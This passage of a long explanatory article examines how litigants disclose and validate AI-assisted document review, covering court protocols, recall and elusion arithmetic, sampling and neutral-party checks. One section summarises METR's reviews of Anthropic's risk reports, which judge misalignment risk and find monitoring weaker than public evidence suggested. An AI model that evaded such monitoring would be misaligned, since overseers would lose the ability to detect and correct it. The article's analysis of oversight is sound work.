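The disagreement continued after *Schulte*. The ruling does not bind other courts, and Favro suggests that requesting parties could still rely on *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014) and *In re Valsartan* (2020), where the courts required more cooperation and disclosure from parties using TAR. Two days after Judge Beeler signed the *Schulte* ruling, another judge in her district ordered the sample of non-responsive documents in *FTC v. Uber*. DISCO, which sells its own AI review tool, points out that the parties in *Uber* had no agreed transparency terms and that the FTC had made a specific challenge.

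A weak clause may be worse for the requesting party than no clause. The *Schulte* plaintiffs had accepted a term that required only notice, so LinkedIn could answer their demands by showing that it had complied.

### What Cerebras agreed to disclose

*James v. Cerebras Systems* is a copyright class action by authors who allege that the AI chip maker Cerebras trained language models on pirated books. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman entered the parties' ESI protocol on July 7, 2026. *Schulte* came first, although Minerva26 describes it as coming a week after *Cerebras*. The two orders do not conflict, because Judge Beeler decided a dispute while Judge Illman approved uncontested terms.

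The protocol has separate rules for search terms, TAR and AI. Its definition of AI review covers large language models and other tools, including software that groups documents by meaning or predicts what to redact. Anyone who uses these tools to decide whether to produce, withhold or redact a document must give the other side a written AI review protocol.

Besides identifying the models and any earlier filtering, that document must state where each model runs, as eDiscovery Today reports. It must also list the types of files the model will not review, such as spreadsheets or badly scanned pages, and describe how the party will review them instead. That information would have answered the *Schulte* plaintiffs' question about files the tool could not analyze.

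Cerebras must disclose all its prompts, templates and settings. If it changes a prompt later, it has three business days to send the opposing side, the authors, a *redline* (a copy with the changes marked). The authors can therefore object to a narrow definition while there is still time to correct it. They can also see what Cerebras's lawyers decided to fix.

Twigger describes an exception for "genuinely proprietary" prompts. A party may withhold such a prompt but must list it in a log and let the opposing lawyers inspect it, who may not show it to their clients. This protects a trade secret from a business competitor but does much less to protect legal strategy, because the opposing lawyers are the people most able to use it.

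The protocol also requires the figures that LinkedIn did not disclose. The producing party must sample the documents that the AI rejected and report recall, precision and elusion, with a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points. If the elusion rate exceeds 3%, the parties must discuss it and the producing party must take corrective measures. It must also report how many documents the model placed in each category and how changes to the prompt affected the results.

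Even under these terms, the authors cannot check that Cerebras ran the prompts it disclosed and must take its word. The protocol does require a party to keep its prompt history and configuration records, which would help a court investigate later.

### Why a company might agree to so much

Twigger's first reaction to the protocol was that she would never agree to any of it. She guesses that Cerebras's lawyers preferred a detailed agreement to a series of expensive motions. Their firm, Keker, Van Nest & Peters, also represents OpenAI in similar copyright cases, where she says OpenAI lost most of its fights over disclosure. A company that expects to lose such a fight can save money and influence the terms by negotiating instead.

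The agreement will still be hard to carry out. Lawyers often revise a prompt many times while testing it, and three business days leaves little time to document each change. Twigger also wonders whether a party must report every update to a model that its vendor changes frequently. She expects only well-funded parties with sophisticated vendors to meet requirements like these.

For most cases, *Cerebras* is probably more useful as a list of possible terms than as a template. The manufacturer could accept the requirements on files, sampling and error rates but refuse to share its prompts. That would give the customers most of what the *Schulte* plaintiffs wanted.

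### Agreements that leave the details open

In February 2025, Tesla and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was suing it, proposed less detailed terms in the same district. Their draft, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Second Stipulated Order Re* (2025), covers any party that intends to use generative AI instead of lawyers to decide which documents are responsive. The parties must try to agree on the technology, the process and a "statistically sound methodology" for measuring recall. The producing party must disclose enough about its tools for the other side "to negotiate on an informed basis".

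This approach lets the parties adapt to a tool they have not chosen yet. It does not guarantee the requesting party a specific figure, and the two sides may disagree about how much information an informed negotiation requires. But a party that refused to discuss recall at all would clearly be breaking the agreement, a claim the *Schulte* plaintiffs could not make about LinkedIn.

A judge can also let the opponent help check the review. In June 2025, in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a court in the same district ordered certain plaintiffs to produce social media material and let Uber audit their lawyers' decisions about which items were responsive. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* explains that Uber could review samples, see how the lawyers had marked them and negotiate over the items it disputed. The court acknowledged that producing parties traditionally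 make those decisions themselves. Uber could check the lawyers' labels without seeing the notes or instructions behind them, but the plaintiffs had to show it some personal material that turned out to be irrelevant.

### When to raise the subject

The customers should ask about AI before they discuss search terms, because they need to know whether the terms will be the only filter or the first of two. The Tesla draft requires a party that is likely to use both search terms and TAR to say so before the two sides negotiate the terms. If the party changes its mind later, it must tell the other side before starting the review.

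A fixed timetable prevents either side from delaying negotiations over disclosure. The *ESI Protocol Order* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts entered in a class action on July 29, gives the parties 30 days after a party responds to document requests to discuss that party's search methods, including any use of AI. Within 50 days of the responses to the first requests, they must submit an agreed protocol for technology-assisted review (TAR) or AI. If they can't agree, each side sends the judge a letter of up to ten pages on the same day.

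At that stage the customers may not have received any documents, so requiring them to show a defect in the production would make little sense. They can ask the judge to set fair rules before the review happens. The same request for an elusion estimate, made six months later, could look like discovery on discovery.

The Massachusetts order also requires the producing party to describe the custodians, sources and dates it will search, and to explain how it will handle videos and other material that keywords cannot find. If it rejects a term that the other side proposes, it must provide a *hit report* showing how many documents the term would add. For example, the customers could propose "Maple" and learn that it appears in 900 documents that no other term catches.

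### What to write into the protocol

The agreement should define AI review by what the software does. A clause that applies whenever software excludes a document from human review would cover a language model, a classifier or whatever replaces them. It would also avoid an argument about whether generative AI counts as technology-assisted review (TAR).

The parties should specify which documents each figure covers. The customers need a figure for the whole search as well as one for the model, since the search terms may have caused most of the losses. The agreement should also say who labels the sample, whether they can see the model's decisions, how they count borderline documents and when the company must repeat the test. The *Schulte* plaintiffs' eight demands make a good checklist.

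The parties also need to agree on what happens if a reported figure is bad. In *Cerebras*, an elusion rate above 3% requires the parties to talk and the producing party to act. Without a threshold, the manufacturer could report a terrible result, and the customers would have to persuade a judge that it mattered.

If the company refuses to disclose its prompt, it could send the customers a commitment to the final version before the main run. It could send a new commitment within three business days of any change and say how many documents it reviewed again. The customers would know when and how often the prompt changed, and a judge could later check the wording.

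Another term, found in both the Massachusetts order and the Tesla draft, would help even if the figures look good. It requires a party to produce responsive documents it already knows about, whether or not its search found them. If the manufacturer's lawyers know about an email discussing the March dinner, they cannot withhold it just because the model marked it irrelevant.

The other term protects the company. The *Cerebras* protocol uses Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), which lets a court order that producing a protected document does not waive its protection in that case or in other federal or state proceedings. A company that chooses to show its prompt to one opponent should make sure the wording covers deliberate as well as accidental disclosure.

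The table ranks the main options roughly by how much they reveal, starting with the least.

| What the producing party discloses | What the opponent can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| That it will use AI to filter documents | Whether it needs to ask more questions | Interim ESI order in *Schulte* |
| The tool, who makes the final decisions and what people will check | Whether the process includes any human checks, but not their results | LinkedIn's answers in May 2026 |
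| A commitment to the prompt | That the wording did not change, once someone opens the commitment | Possible addition to any protocol |
| Recall, precision and elusion, with the sampling method | Whether the reported results meet the agreed standard, if the labels are right | *Cerebras*; refused in *Schulte* |
| Search terms, sources and hit reports | Whether the first filter leaves out obvious people, dates or words | Massachusetts order |
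| A sample of the rejected documents | Whether the producing party labelled them correctly | Audit of the plaintiffs' social media in the Uber passenger cases |
| Prompts, for the opposing lawyers only | Whether the instructions define responsiveness too narrowly | Proprietary prompts in *Cerebras* |
| All prompts and later changes | How the instructions changed after the first disclosure, and whether the changes narrowed the search | Other prompts in *Cerebras* |

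## Testing the results by random sampling

The manufacturer estimates the model's recall without revealing the prompt by comparing the model's decisions with those of people who read random samples of the accepted and rejected documents. The customers can check the arithmetic from six numbers, but they have good reason to ask who drew the samples and who read them.

### The arithmetic of recall, precision and elusion

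Let TP (true positives) be the responsive documents that the model marked responsive, and FP (false positives) the irrelevant ones it marked responsive by mistake. Let FN (false negatives) be the responsive documents it missed, and TN (true negatives) the irrelevant ones it correctly set aside. Then:

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Elusion = FN / (FN + TN)

Recall and elusion both depend on how many responsive documents the model missed. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the model found. Elusion is the missed documents as a share of everything the model set aside, most of which is usually irrelevant.

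This matters for the 3% ceiling on elusion in the *Cerebras* protocol. Suppose two companies, in separate lawsuits, each review 200,000 documents and have an elusion rate of exactly 3%.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents marked responsive | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Of those, really responsive | 18,000 | 4,500 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Documents set aside | 180,000 | 195,000 |
| Responsive documents missed (3% of those set aside) | 5,400 | 5,850 |
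| Recall | 18,000 / 23,400 = 77% | 4,500 / 10,350 = 43% |

Both companies meet the ceiling, but Company B missed more than half of its responsive documents. Under the *Cerebras* terms, Company B would have to report its recall, so the other side would at least see the problem. However, its elusion rate would not require it to take corrective measures.

The ceiling is even less informative when responsive documents are rare. If only 1% of a collection is responsive, a review that finds nothing has an elusion rate of 1%. Grossman and Cormack use this example in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020) to argue that "by itself, elusion conveys no useful information". Courts in several countries relied on their earlier work when they first approved technology-assisted review.

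High precision doesn't show that a search found most of the relevant documents, because precision measures only the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search a collection of documents about a train accident. The searchers kept going until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%, although 79% of what they retrieved was relevant.

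### How many documents to read

The usual formula for the size of a random sample is:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here *e* is the margin of error and *p* is the share that the sample estimates, such as the elusion rate. The value of *z* depends on the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95%, so about 95 out of 100 such samples would give an estimate within *e* of the true share. Since nobody knows *p* in advance, lawyers usually set it at 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of two percentage points then requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or 2,401 documents.

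The size of the collection has almost no effect on the sample size needed. A sample of 2,401 documents is about as accurate for a collection of 20 million as for one of 200,000. A smaller margin of error requires a much larger sample, because *e* is squared. A five-point margin requires only 385 documents, which is why Twigger says that the two-point margin in *Cerebras* requires about six times as much reading.

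The parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* fought over these numbers and over the plaintiffs' prompts. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a two-point margin, which takes about 3,400 documents, while OpenAI proposed the sample of 385. They also disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. The law firm Sidley reports that Magistrate Judge Robert Illman, who later entered the *Cerebras* protocol, ruled on the dispute in July 2024. He required each side to disclose how it tested its searches and arrived at its confidence level, but he did not choose a sample size. The producing party also had to disclose its *end-to-end recall*, the share of responsive documents in the whole collection that its process identified.

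This figure accounts for documents missed by the search terms as well as by the model. If people also review the model's selections before production, the figure reflects their mistakes too. Grossman and Cormack calculate that three such stages, each with a recall of 85%, would together find only 61% of the responsive documents.

In a 2025 case that artists brought against the image-generation company Stability AI, another judge in the same district held that an ESI protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures". EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* reports that the defendants' draft did not mention validation.

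### When responsive documents are rare

The two-point margin of error for a sample of 2,401 documents applies to a share of the whole sample. Recall is a share of only the responsive documents, and there may be very few of them, so its margin is wider than the two points lawyers often assume.

Suppose only 2,000 of the manufacturer's 200,000 documents, or 1%, are responsive. A random sample of 2,401 documents would contain about 24 responsive ones. If the model had found 18 of those 24, the company would estimate its recall at 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 90%. To estimate recall within two percentage points by the same formula, the sample would need 2,401 responsive documents, more than the 2,000 in the collection.

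It helps to sample the rejected documents separately. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if people read 1,600 of them and find nothing responsive, they can be 95% confident that no more than 0.23% of the rejected documents are responsive. Out of 180,000, that would be at most about 410. A company that had found 18,000 responsive documents could be confident that it had missed only a small share. But if it had found only 500, its recall could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

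### Estimating recall from two samples

Most published methods therefore use one sample of the documents the review accepted and a larger one of those it rejected. Under the Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a draft agreement that litigants can adapt, the producing party draws 400 accepted documents and 3,400 rejected ones and shuffles them together. People then label all 3,800 without knowing which group each came from.

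Suppose the manufacturer does this after its model has marked 20,000 documents responsive and rejected 180,000. The reviewers find 360 responsive documents among the 400 and 102 among the 3,400. The company can then estimate:

Responsive documents found = 360/400 × 20,000 = 18,000

Responsive documents missed = 102/3,400 × 180,000 = 5,400

Recall = 18,000 / (18,000 + 5,400) = 77%

These are Company A's figures from the table. The model protocol treats an estimate of 75% or more as high enough, so the company passes. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 73% to 80%, so its true recall could be slightly below the threshold. The customers could ask for the lower end of the interval to be at least 75%, but the company would then need a better review or a larger sample to pass.

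To repeat this calculation, the customers need the sizes of the two groups, the sizes of the two samples and the number of responsive documents in each sample. None of these numbers reveals anything about the prompt. The protocol also lets the producing party keep its training documents secret, and a company using a language model could argue that its prompt should stay secret too.

Search terms need a separate test, for which The Future Society/IEEE recommend sampling 400 documents that matched the terms and 6,000 that did not. The terms pass this numerical test if they excluded no more than one responsive document for every ten they kept. The producing party must disclose the six numbers and hand over any unprivileged responsive documents in the samples. In the manufacturer's case, this could reveal messages about "Project Maple" that the search terms had excluded.

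### What an average can hide

Recall doesn't reflect how important each document is, so the model protocol also has someone assess the missed documents in the sample. An important missed document counts against the review, even if recall is high, when it contains information that the party can't recover from the documents it kept.

Random sampling is good at detecting common mistakes, but it can easily miss a few crucial documents because the assessment only covers documents in the sample. If the model rejected 20 emails about the March dinner, a random sample of 3,400 out of 180,000 documents would have less than a one-in-three chance of including any of them. A sample of 300 would have a chance of about 3%.

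An average can also hide poor performance on a whole topic. Suppose there are 20,000 documents about price announcements and 1,000 about meetings with distributors, and the customers request both sets. If the model finds 90% of the first set and 10% of the second, its overall recall is 86%, which looks excellent even though the customers have received only 100 documents about the meetings.

Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, describe how, when a party trains one classifier on several requests at once, documents on the larger topic can dominate the training, so the classifier never learns to recognize the smaller one. A language model can also misunderstand one request. Average recall across the requests would hide either error. Guha and colleagues favor better measurements over more disclosure of the process. A party could report recall separately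 for each major request, although each figure would need its own sample.

### Why the company's own reviewers can repeat its mistake

A sample can also mislead if the people labelling it misunderstand the request. Suppose the customers ask for all documents about the price rise. The manufacturer's lawyers decide that this covers only the final decision, not the earlier discussions with distributors. They write this into the prompt, and the model rejects 10,000 documents about those discussions.

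The company's reviewers use the same definition when they label the sample, so they mark those documents non-responsive too. They count only the 5,400 documents that the model missed under the narrow definition, and the company honestly reports a recall of 77%. Under the customers' definition, the model missed 15,400 documents and its recall was 54%. A larger sample would not help, because the reviewers could read all 180,000 rejected documents and still report 77%.

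The customers would probably notice the problem if they read a random sample of 300 rejected documents themselves. About 17 would be about the distributors, and the chance that the sample contained none is less than one in ten million. The customers could show those documents to the judge without having seen the prompt, but the company would also have to reveal more than 270 documents that have nothing to do with the case.

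### *FTC v. Uber*: were the reviewers too strict?

*FTC v. Uber* involved this kind of disagreement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges in *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff v. Uber Technologies, Inc. and Uber USA, LLC* that Uber charged people for its Uber One subscription without their consent and made the charges hard to stop. Uber was using a classifier to find responsive documents in its employees' files, with a target recall of 75%. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* describes what happened when the FTC saw the first results.

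Uber produced about 18,000 documents and said it was 25% finished. The FTC calculated a final total of about 72,000 and called this "a shockingly low figure". Uber replied that the 25% did not include Slack messages and that it would probably produce about 156,000. The two sides also disagreed about why only 10% of the documents under review were responsive. Uber said its broad search terms brought in a lot of irrelevant material. The FTC suspected Uber's reviewers were reading the FTC's requests too narrowly.

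The FTC asked Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%. A party that just meets the 75% target misses one responsive document in four, compared with about one in seven at 85%. The judge refused on July 2, 2026, because Uber had to finish producing these documents by July 13 and it was too late to change the target.

Even the higher target might not have addressed the FTC's main suspicion. If Uber measured recall against its own reviewers' labels, as producing parties generally do, it could have found 85% of the documents those reviewers considered responsive and still left out every document they had wrongly rejected.

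The FTC also asked for a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive, and Judge Hixson agreed. On the 10% rate, he wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to produce 300 unprivileged documents by July 10 from the seed set, the documents Uber first used to train its classifier. Uber wanted to draw them from the classifier's output instead, but the FTC wanted to know whether the labels had been wrong from the start. Sampling the output would also have had to wait until after the July 13 deadline.

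Uber argued that its training documents were work product because they would reveal its lawyers' thinking. The judge answered that by this reasoning the documents marked responsive would also be work product, and no document review could ever lead to a production.

### The precedent from New York

Both sides in *Uber* relied on *Winfield et al v. City Of New York* (Parker, 2017). In *Winfield*, three Black residents of New York challenged a policy that reserved half the apartments in some affordable-housing lotteries for people who lived in the area. They claimed that the city's reviewers had trained its classifier badly by marking too many documents non-responsive.

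The residents had evidence of this only because the city had replaced five supposedly irrelevant documents with placeholder pages but accidentally left their text readable. Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker found that the city had mislabelled all five. She also found that the city had withheld another 15 documents as non-responsive after dropping its claim that they were privileged, although nearly all of them were responsive to some degree.

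Parker did not think that 20 documents out of about 100,000 showed the whole process was unreliable. She still ordered the city to produce 400 randomly chosen non-responsive documents, 300 from one group of employees and 100 from another, which only the residents' lawyers and experts could see. She cited the examples of mislabelling, the large number of documents and the low proportion found to be responsive.

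The residents also wanted to know the score a document needed for the classifier to treat it as responsive. Parker refused, partly because the residents were already getting the sample. The manufacturer can cite this as precedent for offering documents instead of details about its process.

The expense was small too. The city had spent over $350,000 reviewing more than 100,000 documents, or about $3.50 each. At that price, reading 300 documents would cost about $1,000, and reading the 3,800 in the model protocol about $13,000.

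### What 300 documents can show

Neither Uber nor the FTC appears to have published the results for the 300 documents. If the FTC had agreed with every label, it could have been 95% confident that the reviewers had wrongly rejected less than about 1% of the documents they marked non-responsive. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 documents without a single error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

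That would have been strong evidence for Uber. With a responsiveness rate of 10%, the reviewers marked about 100 of every 1,000 documents responsive and 900 non-responsive. If 1% of the 900 were errors, the reviewers would have wrongly rejected nine documents. Assuming the 100 they accepted were right, they would have found at least 100 of 109 responsive documents, or about 92%.

If the FTC had instead found 30 responsive documents among the 300, the estimated error rate would have been 10%. That would have meant that the reviewers had rejected about 90 responsive documents for every 100 they accepted, which would have confirmed the FTC's suspicion. The judge had said that he could order Uber to retrain the classifier if the sample revealed improper training.

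Even a perfect result would have shown only that people had labelled the seed set correctly. A classifier can learn from correct labels and still miss many relevant documents, so the FTC would also have needed a sample of the documents the classifier rejected. A company that uses a language model has no such seed set. Its opponent should ask for a random sample of the documents the model rejected, which would test the instructions and the model's performance together.

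### Keeping the sample honest

In *Uber* and *Winfield*, the producing party drew the sample itself, and the opponent had to trust that it was random. A company could leave out awkward documents or change their labels before drawing the sample. Commitments offer a way to prevent this. The manufacturer could number its 200,000 documents and send the customers a salted hash for each one, covering its text and the model's decision. The customers would then choose a random starting number for a standard program that picks the sample. The manufacturer could not have known which documents the program would pick, and the customers could not have targeted particular documents, because they had seen only hashes. The manufacturer would reveal the 300 chosen documents with their salts, and the customers could check each one against its hash. This would not help with documents that the manufacturer had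 left off the list entirely.

The people labelling a validation sample should not know what the model decided. Grossman and Cormack warn that this knowledge influences reviewers whatever their motives, and that even the order of the documents can reveal those decisions, so their method and the model protocol both shuffle the samples together. An opponent's check is harder to make blind. The FTC knew that Uber had marked all 300 documents non-responsive, and it had an interest in disagreeing, so a judge may have to decide which objections are fair.

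The parties should also fix the sample size, the passing score and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result. Suppose the manufacturer's true recall is 73% and it needs an estimate of 75% to pass. With the model protocol's sample sizes, it has about a one-in-eight chance of passing by luck. If it secretly draws five samples and reports the best one, its chance rises to about one in two. If the lawyers revise the prompt to correct mistakes they found in one sample, they need a new sample for the final test, because recall measured on the same documents will be too high.

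None of these rules can stop a company from keeping an embarrassing document out of the sample by calling it privileged. Both judges limited their samples to unprivileged documents, and Parker noted that the city might have to draw more than 300 documents because the privileged ones would need replacing. Even an honest claim of privilege can be wrong. When Parker had the city justify its privilege claims for 80 other documents, it maintained them for only 20. The manufacturer should therefore list every document it removes from the sample and give the reason, but the customers can't read those documents to check the reason.

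## Letting a neutral party see what the opponent may not

A judge can read the documents that the manufacturer removed from its sample as privileged, and decide whether it was right to remove them, without showing them to the customers. The judge can read the prompt the same way. Lawyers call this *in camera* review. It is one of several arrangements that let someone else see more of the secret than the opponent does.

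| Who sees the secret | Main cost | Who must be trusted | What the opponent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Court time | The judge, to understand the technology without the opponent's help | The ruling and its reasons |
| A special master | Professional fees, which the parties pay | The master, to be competent and impartial | The master's findings |
| The opponent's lawyers only | Lawyers cannot discuss the material with their client | The opposing lawyers, to keep the secret and not exploit it | The lawyers learn everything and the client nothing |
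| A regulator | Specialist public staff | The regulator, to be thorough and keep the secret | Often only the outcome |
| A private auditor | Fees, or staff time to answer questions | The auditor, to stay independent of the company that lets it in | A published opinion, sometimes with parts removed |

### Judges and special masters

A prompt is well suited to private inspection because it is only a few pages long, and a judge can easily compare it with the customers' request. If the manufacturer's prompt excludes early discussions with distributors, the judge could notice this within minutes.

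In *Winfield*, Judge Parker similarly had New York City explain how it had trained its classifier and its reviewers in a submission that only she read. She concluded that the training was appropriate but still ordered the random sample.

The drawback is that the judge hears from only one side. The customers might know from a former employee that executives called the price rise "Project Maple", but they can't point out that a prompt they haven't seen omits the name. They could instead give the judge a list of questions, such as whether the prompt mentions any code names or limits the request to the final decision. Each answer would reveal a little about the prompt, so the company should be able to object to a question before the judge answers it.

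Getting a judge to look can also be difficult. A party may want a judge to privately read privileged documents for evidence that a client used a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Zolin* (1989), that party must first offer facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the documents may contain such evidence. The ruling does not cover ordinary disputes about document review, but the *Schulte* plaintiffs faced a similar obstacle when Judge Beeler required them to identify a specific deficiency.

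A *special master* is an outside expert a court appoints to handle part of a case. Federal Rule 53 allows this for pretrial matters that no available judge can deal with effectively and promptly. In the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation in Illinois, the court appointed Maura Grossman, a specialist in review software, and in 2018 it adopted a detailed protocol for testing the parties' searches.

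A master can spend days on questions that a judge would have to settle in an hour. For example, the master could question the manufacturer's lawyers about their drafts, or run the committed prompt on a few hundred documents to see whether the decisions match. The master would need to speak to one side alone, and the order appointing the master must say when that is allowed. The expense may be hard to justify in a small case. At an assumed rate of $700 an hour, forty hours of work would cost $28,000, compared with about $1,000 for reading a sample of 300 documents.

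### Opposing lawyers and regulators

Rule 26(c) lets a court order that a party reveal a trade secret only in a specified way, and judges often limit such material to the opponent's outside lawyers and experts. This works well for a formula or a customer list, but not for legal strategy such as the proprietary prompts in *Cerebras*. The customers could instead hire a separate lawyer who does no other work on the case and reports only whether the prompt's definitions are fair. Merging companies use a similar arrangement, called a *clean team*, to study each other's prices before they may share them more widely.

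A regulator may be entitled to see much more. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, a national authority can examine a high-risk system's documentation and training data. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found that tests based on the other material are not enough. Article 78 allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. It also requires the European Commission, national authorities, the organizations that certify high-risk systems and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain.

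These duties protect a company from its competitors. They do not stop an authority from using what it learns in a case against the company, and they do not give a member of the public who doubts the authority's conclusion the right to see the evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Private evaluators of AI companies have less power than a judge or regulator because they usually see only what the company agrees to show them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and gives METR a fuller one.

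*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developers did not intend). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

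Readers with only the public version could not have discovered this about the monitoring, and they still cannot check it. They can learn from the review that the hidden examples made Anthropic look worse, but not what happened in those examples or whether another expert would agree.

METR's access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on the internal risk report, so they relied on Anthropic's description of the evidence rather than the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic commented on a draft.

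METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

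This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, with a few noted exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, an outsider could not tell a nearly complete report from a heavily censored one. Any neutral party who examines the manufacturer's prompt should have the same right to disclose redactions and whether the findings depend on them.

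Private access can also reveal differences between what a company tells the public and what it believes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a passage about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version called the speedup significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

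SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. SE Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such relationships would probably disqualify an accountant.

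METR does not appear to simply approve what Anthropic writes. In May 2026, for example, it found that part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026). But METR lacks a judge's authority. A company that withholds records from a judge risks losing its case, whereas METR can only complain or leave if Anthropic withholds records from it.

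### Showing the opponent only the borderline documents

The customers would not need to trust a neutral's verdict as much if they could check the evidence for it themselves. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) introduces the *critical points protocol* for this purpose. The neutral holds the documents and does calculations but never has to decide whether a document is responsive. The protocol does not use the company's prompt, so nobody outside the company has to see it.

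The protocol assumes that a *linear classifier* could sort the documents correctly. Such a classifier treats each document as a point in space and separates the responsive points from the rest with a straight line, or with a flat surface if there are more than two dimensions. In the simplest case, each document has a single score and the boundary is a cut-off. The procedure has six steps:

1. The company gives the neutral all the documents and says which ones are responsive.
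2. The neutral checks whether any straight boundary could separate the two groups. If none could, some of the labels must be wrong, and the neutral sends everything to the opponent.
3. The neutral takes each document labelled non-responsive and tests what would happen if it were responsive and all the other labels stayed the same. If a straight boundary could still separate the groups, the document is a *critical point*.
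4. The neutral sends the opponent the critical points and the documents that the company labelled responsive.
5. The opponent labels these documents, and the court settles any disagreement.
6. The neutral uses only the confirmed labels to work out which other documents could still be responsive, and sends those to the opponent as well.

Suppose there are ten documents with scores from 1 to 10, and those scoring 7 or more are responsive. If the company labels them honestly, the neutral finds one critical point, number 6, because the cut-off could be just below 6 without contradicting any other label. Number 5 is not critical, because no cut-off could make 5 responsive and leave 6 out. The neutral sends the opponent numbers 6 to 10. Once the opponent agrees that 6 is non-responsive, it knows that 1 to 5 are non-responsive too, without seeing them.

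Now suppose the company tries to hide number 7 by labelling it non-responsive. Number 7 becomes the critical point, so the neutral sends it to the opponent along with 8, 9 and 10. The opponent says that 7 is responsive, and the court agrees. The opponent has now seen four responsive documents and no confirmed non-responsive one, so the cut-off could be anywhere below 7 and the neutral has to release all ten. The company has failed to hide number 7 and has exposed six irrelevant documents instead of one.

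Hiding number 9 would fail even sooner. No cut-off could separate 9 from both 8 and 10, so the neutral party would release everything at the second step.

### What the protocol guarantees and assumes

If its assumptions hold, the opponent always receives every responsive document, and the company does best by labelling honestly. The neutral party's calculations are also feasible in principle, since each one only requires checking whether a straight boundary exists.

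Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan also prove that an honest company could not reveal less under any other protocol that guarantees the opponent every responsive document. A protocol that never showed the opponent number 6 would run in exactly the same way if number 6 were responsive, and the opponent would then miss a document it was entitled to.

The company has to give the neutral every document, including private and irrelevant ones. The designers argue that this requires less of the company's lawyers than ordinary discovery does, because they have no discretion and so cannot excuse a missing file by claiming they thought it was irrelevant. The designers suggest that the court, or a company that already stores the emails, could act as the neutral. Either would still have to notice if the company left something out, so the protocol supports a result claim but not a coverage claim. The company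 would also have to remove privileged documents beforehand, and the opponent would have to trust the company or a judge to remove the right ones.

The neutral must do the calculations correctly and keep the other documents secret. A protected processor might be able to replace the neutral. The parties and the court must also be able to recognize a responsive document, which lawyers often fail to do consistently.

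The assumption of a perfect straight boundary is the hardest to satisfy. With many dimensions, there can also be far more than one critical point. Bhandari and Shan (2025), in *Verifying Classification with Limited Disclosure*, show that the number depends on the *margin*, the gap between the boundary and the nearest document, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For a margin γ above one third, the opponent sees at most this many non-responsive documents:

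(2 + 2γ) / (3γ − 1)

However large the collection is, a margin of 0.5 gives a limit of 6, and a margin of 0.4 gives a limit of 14. At a margin of exactly one third, the number can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, and below one third it can grow exponentially. A large margin seems unlikely because real collections contain many borderline documents.

### Allowing for mistakes

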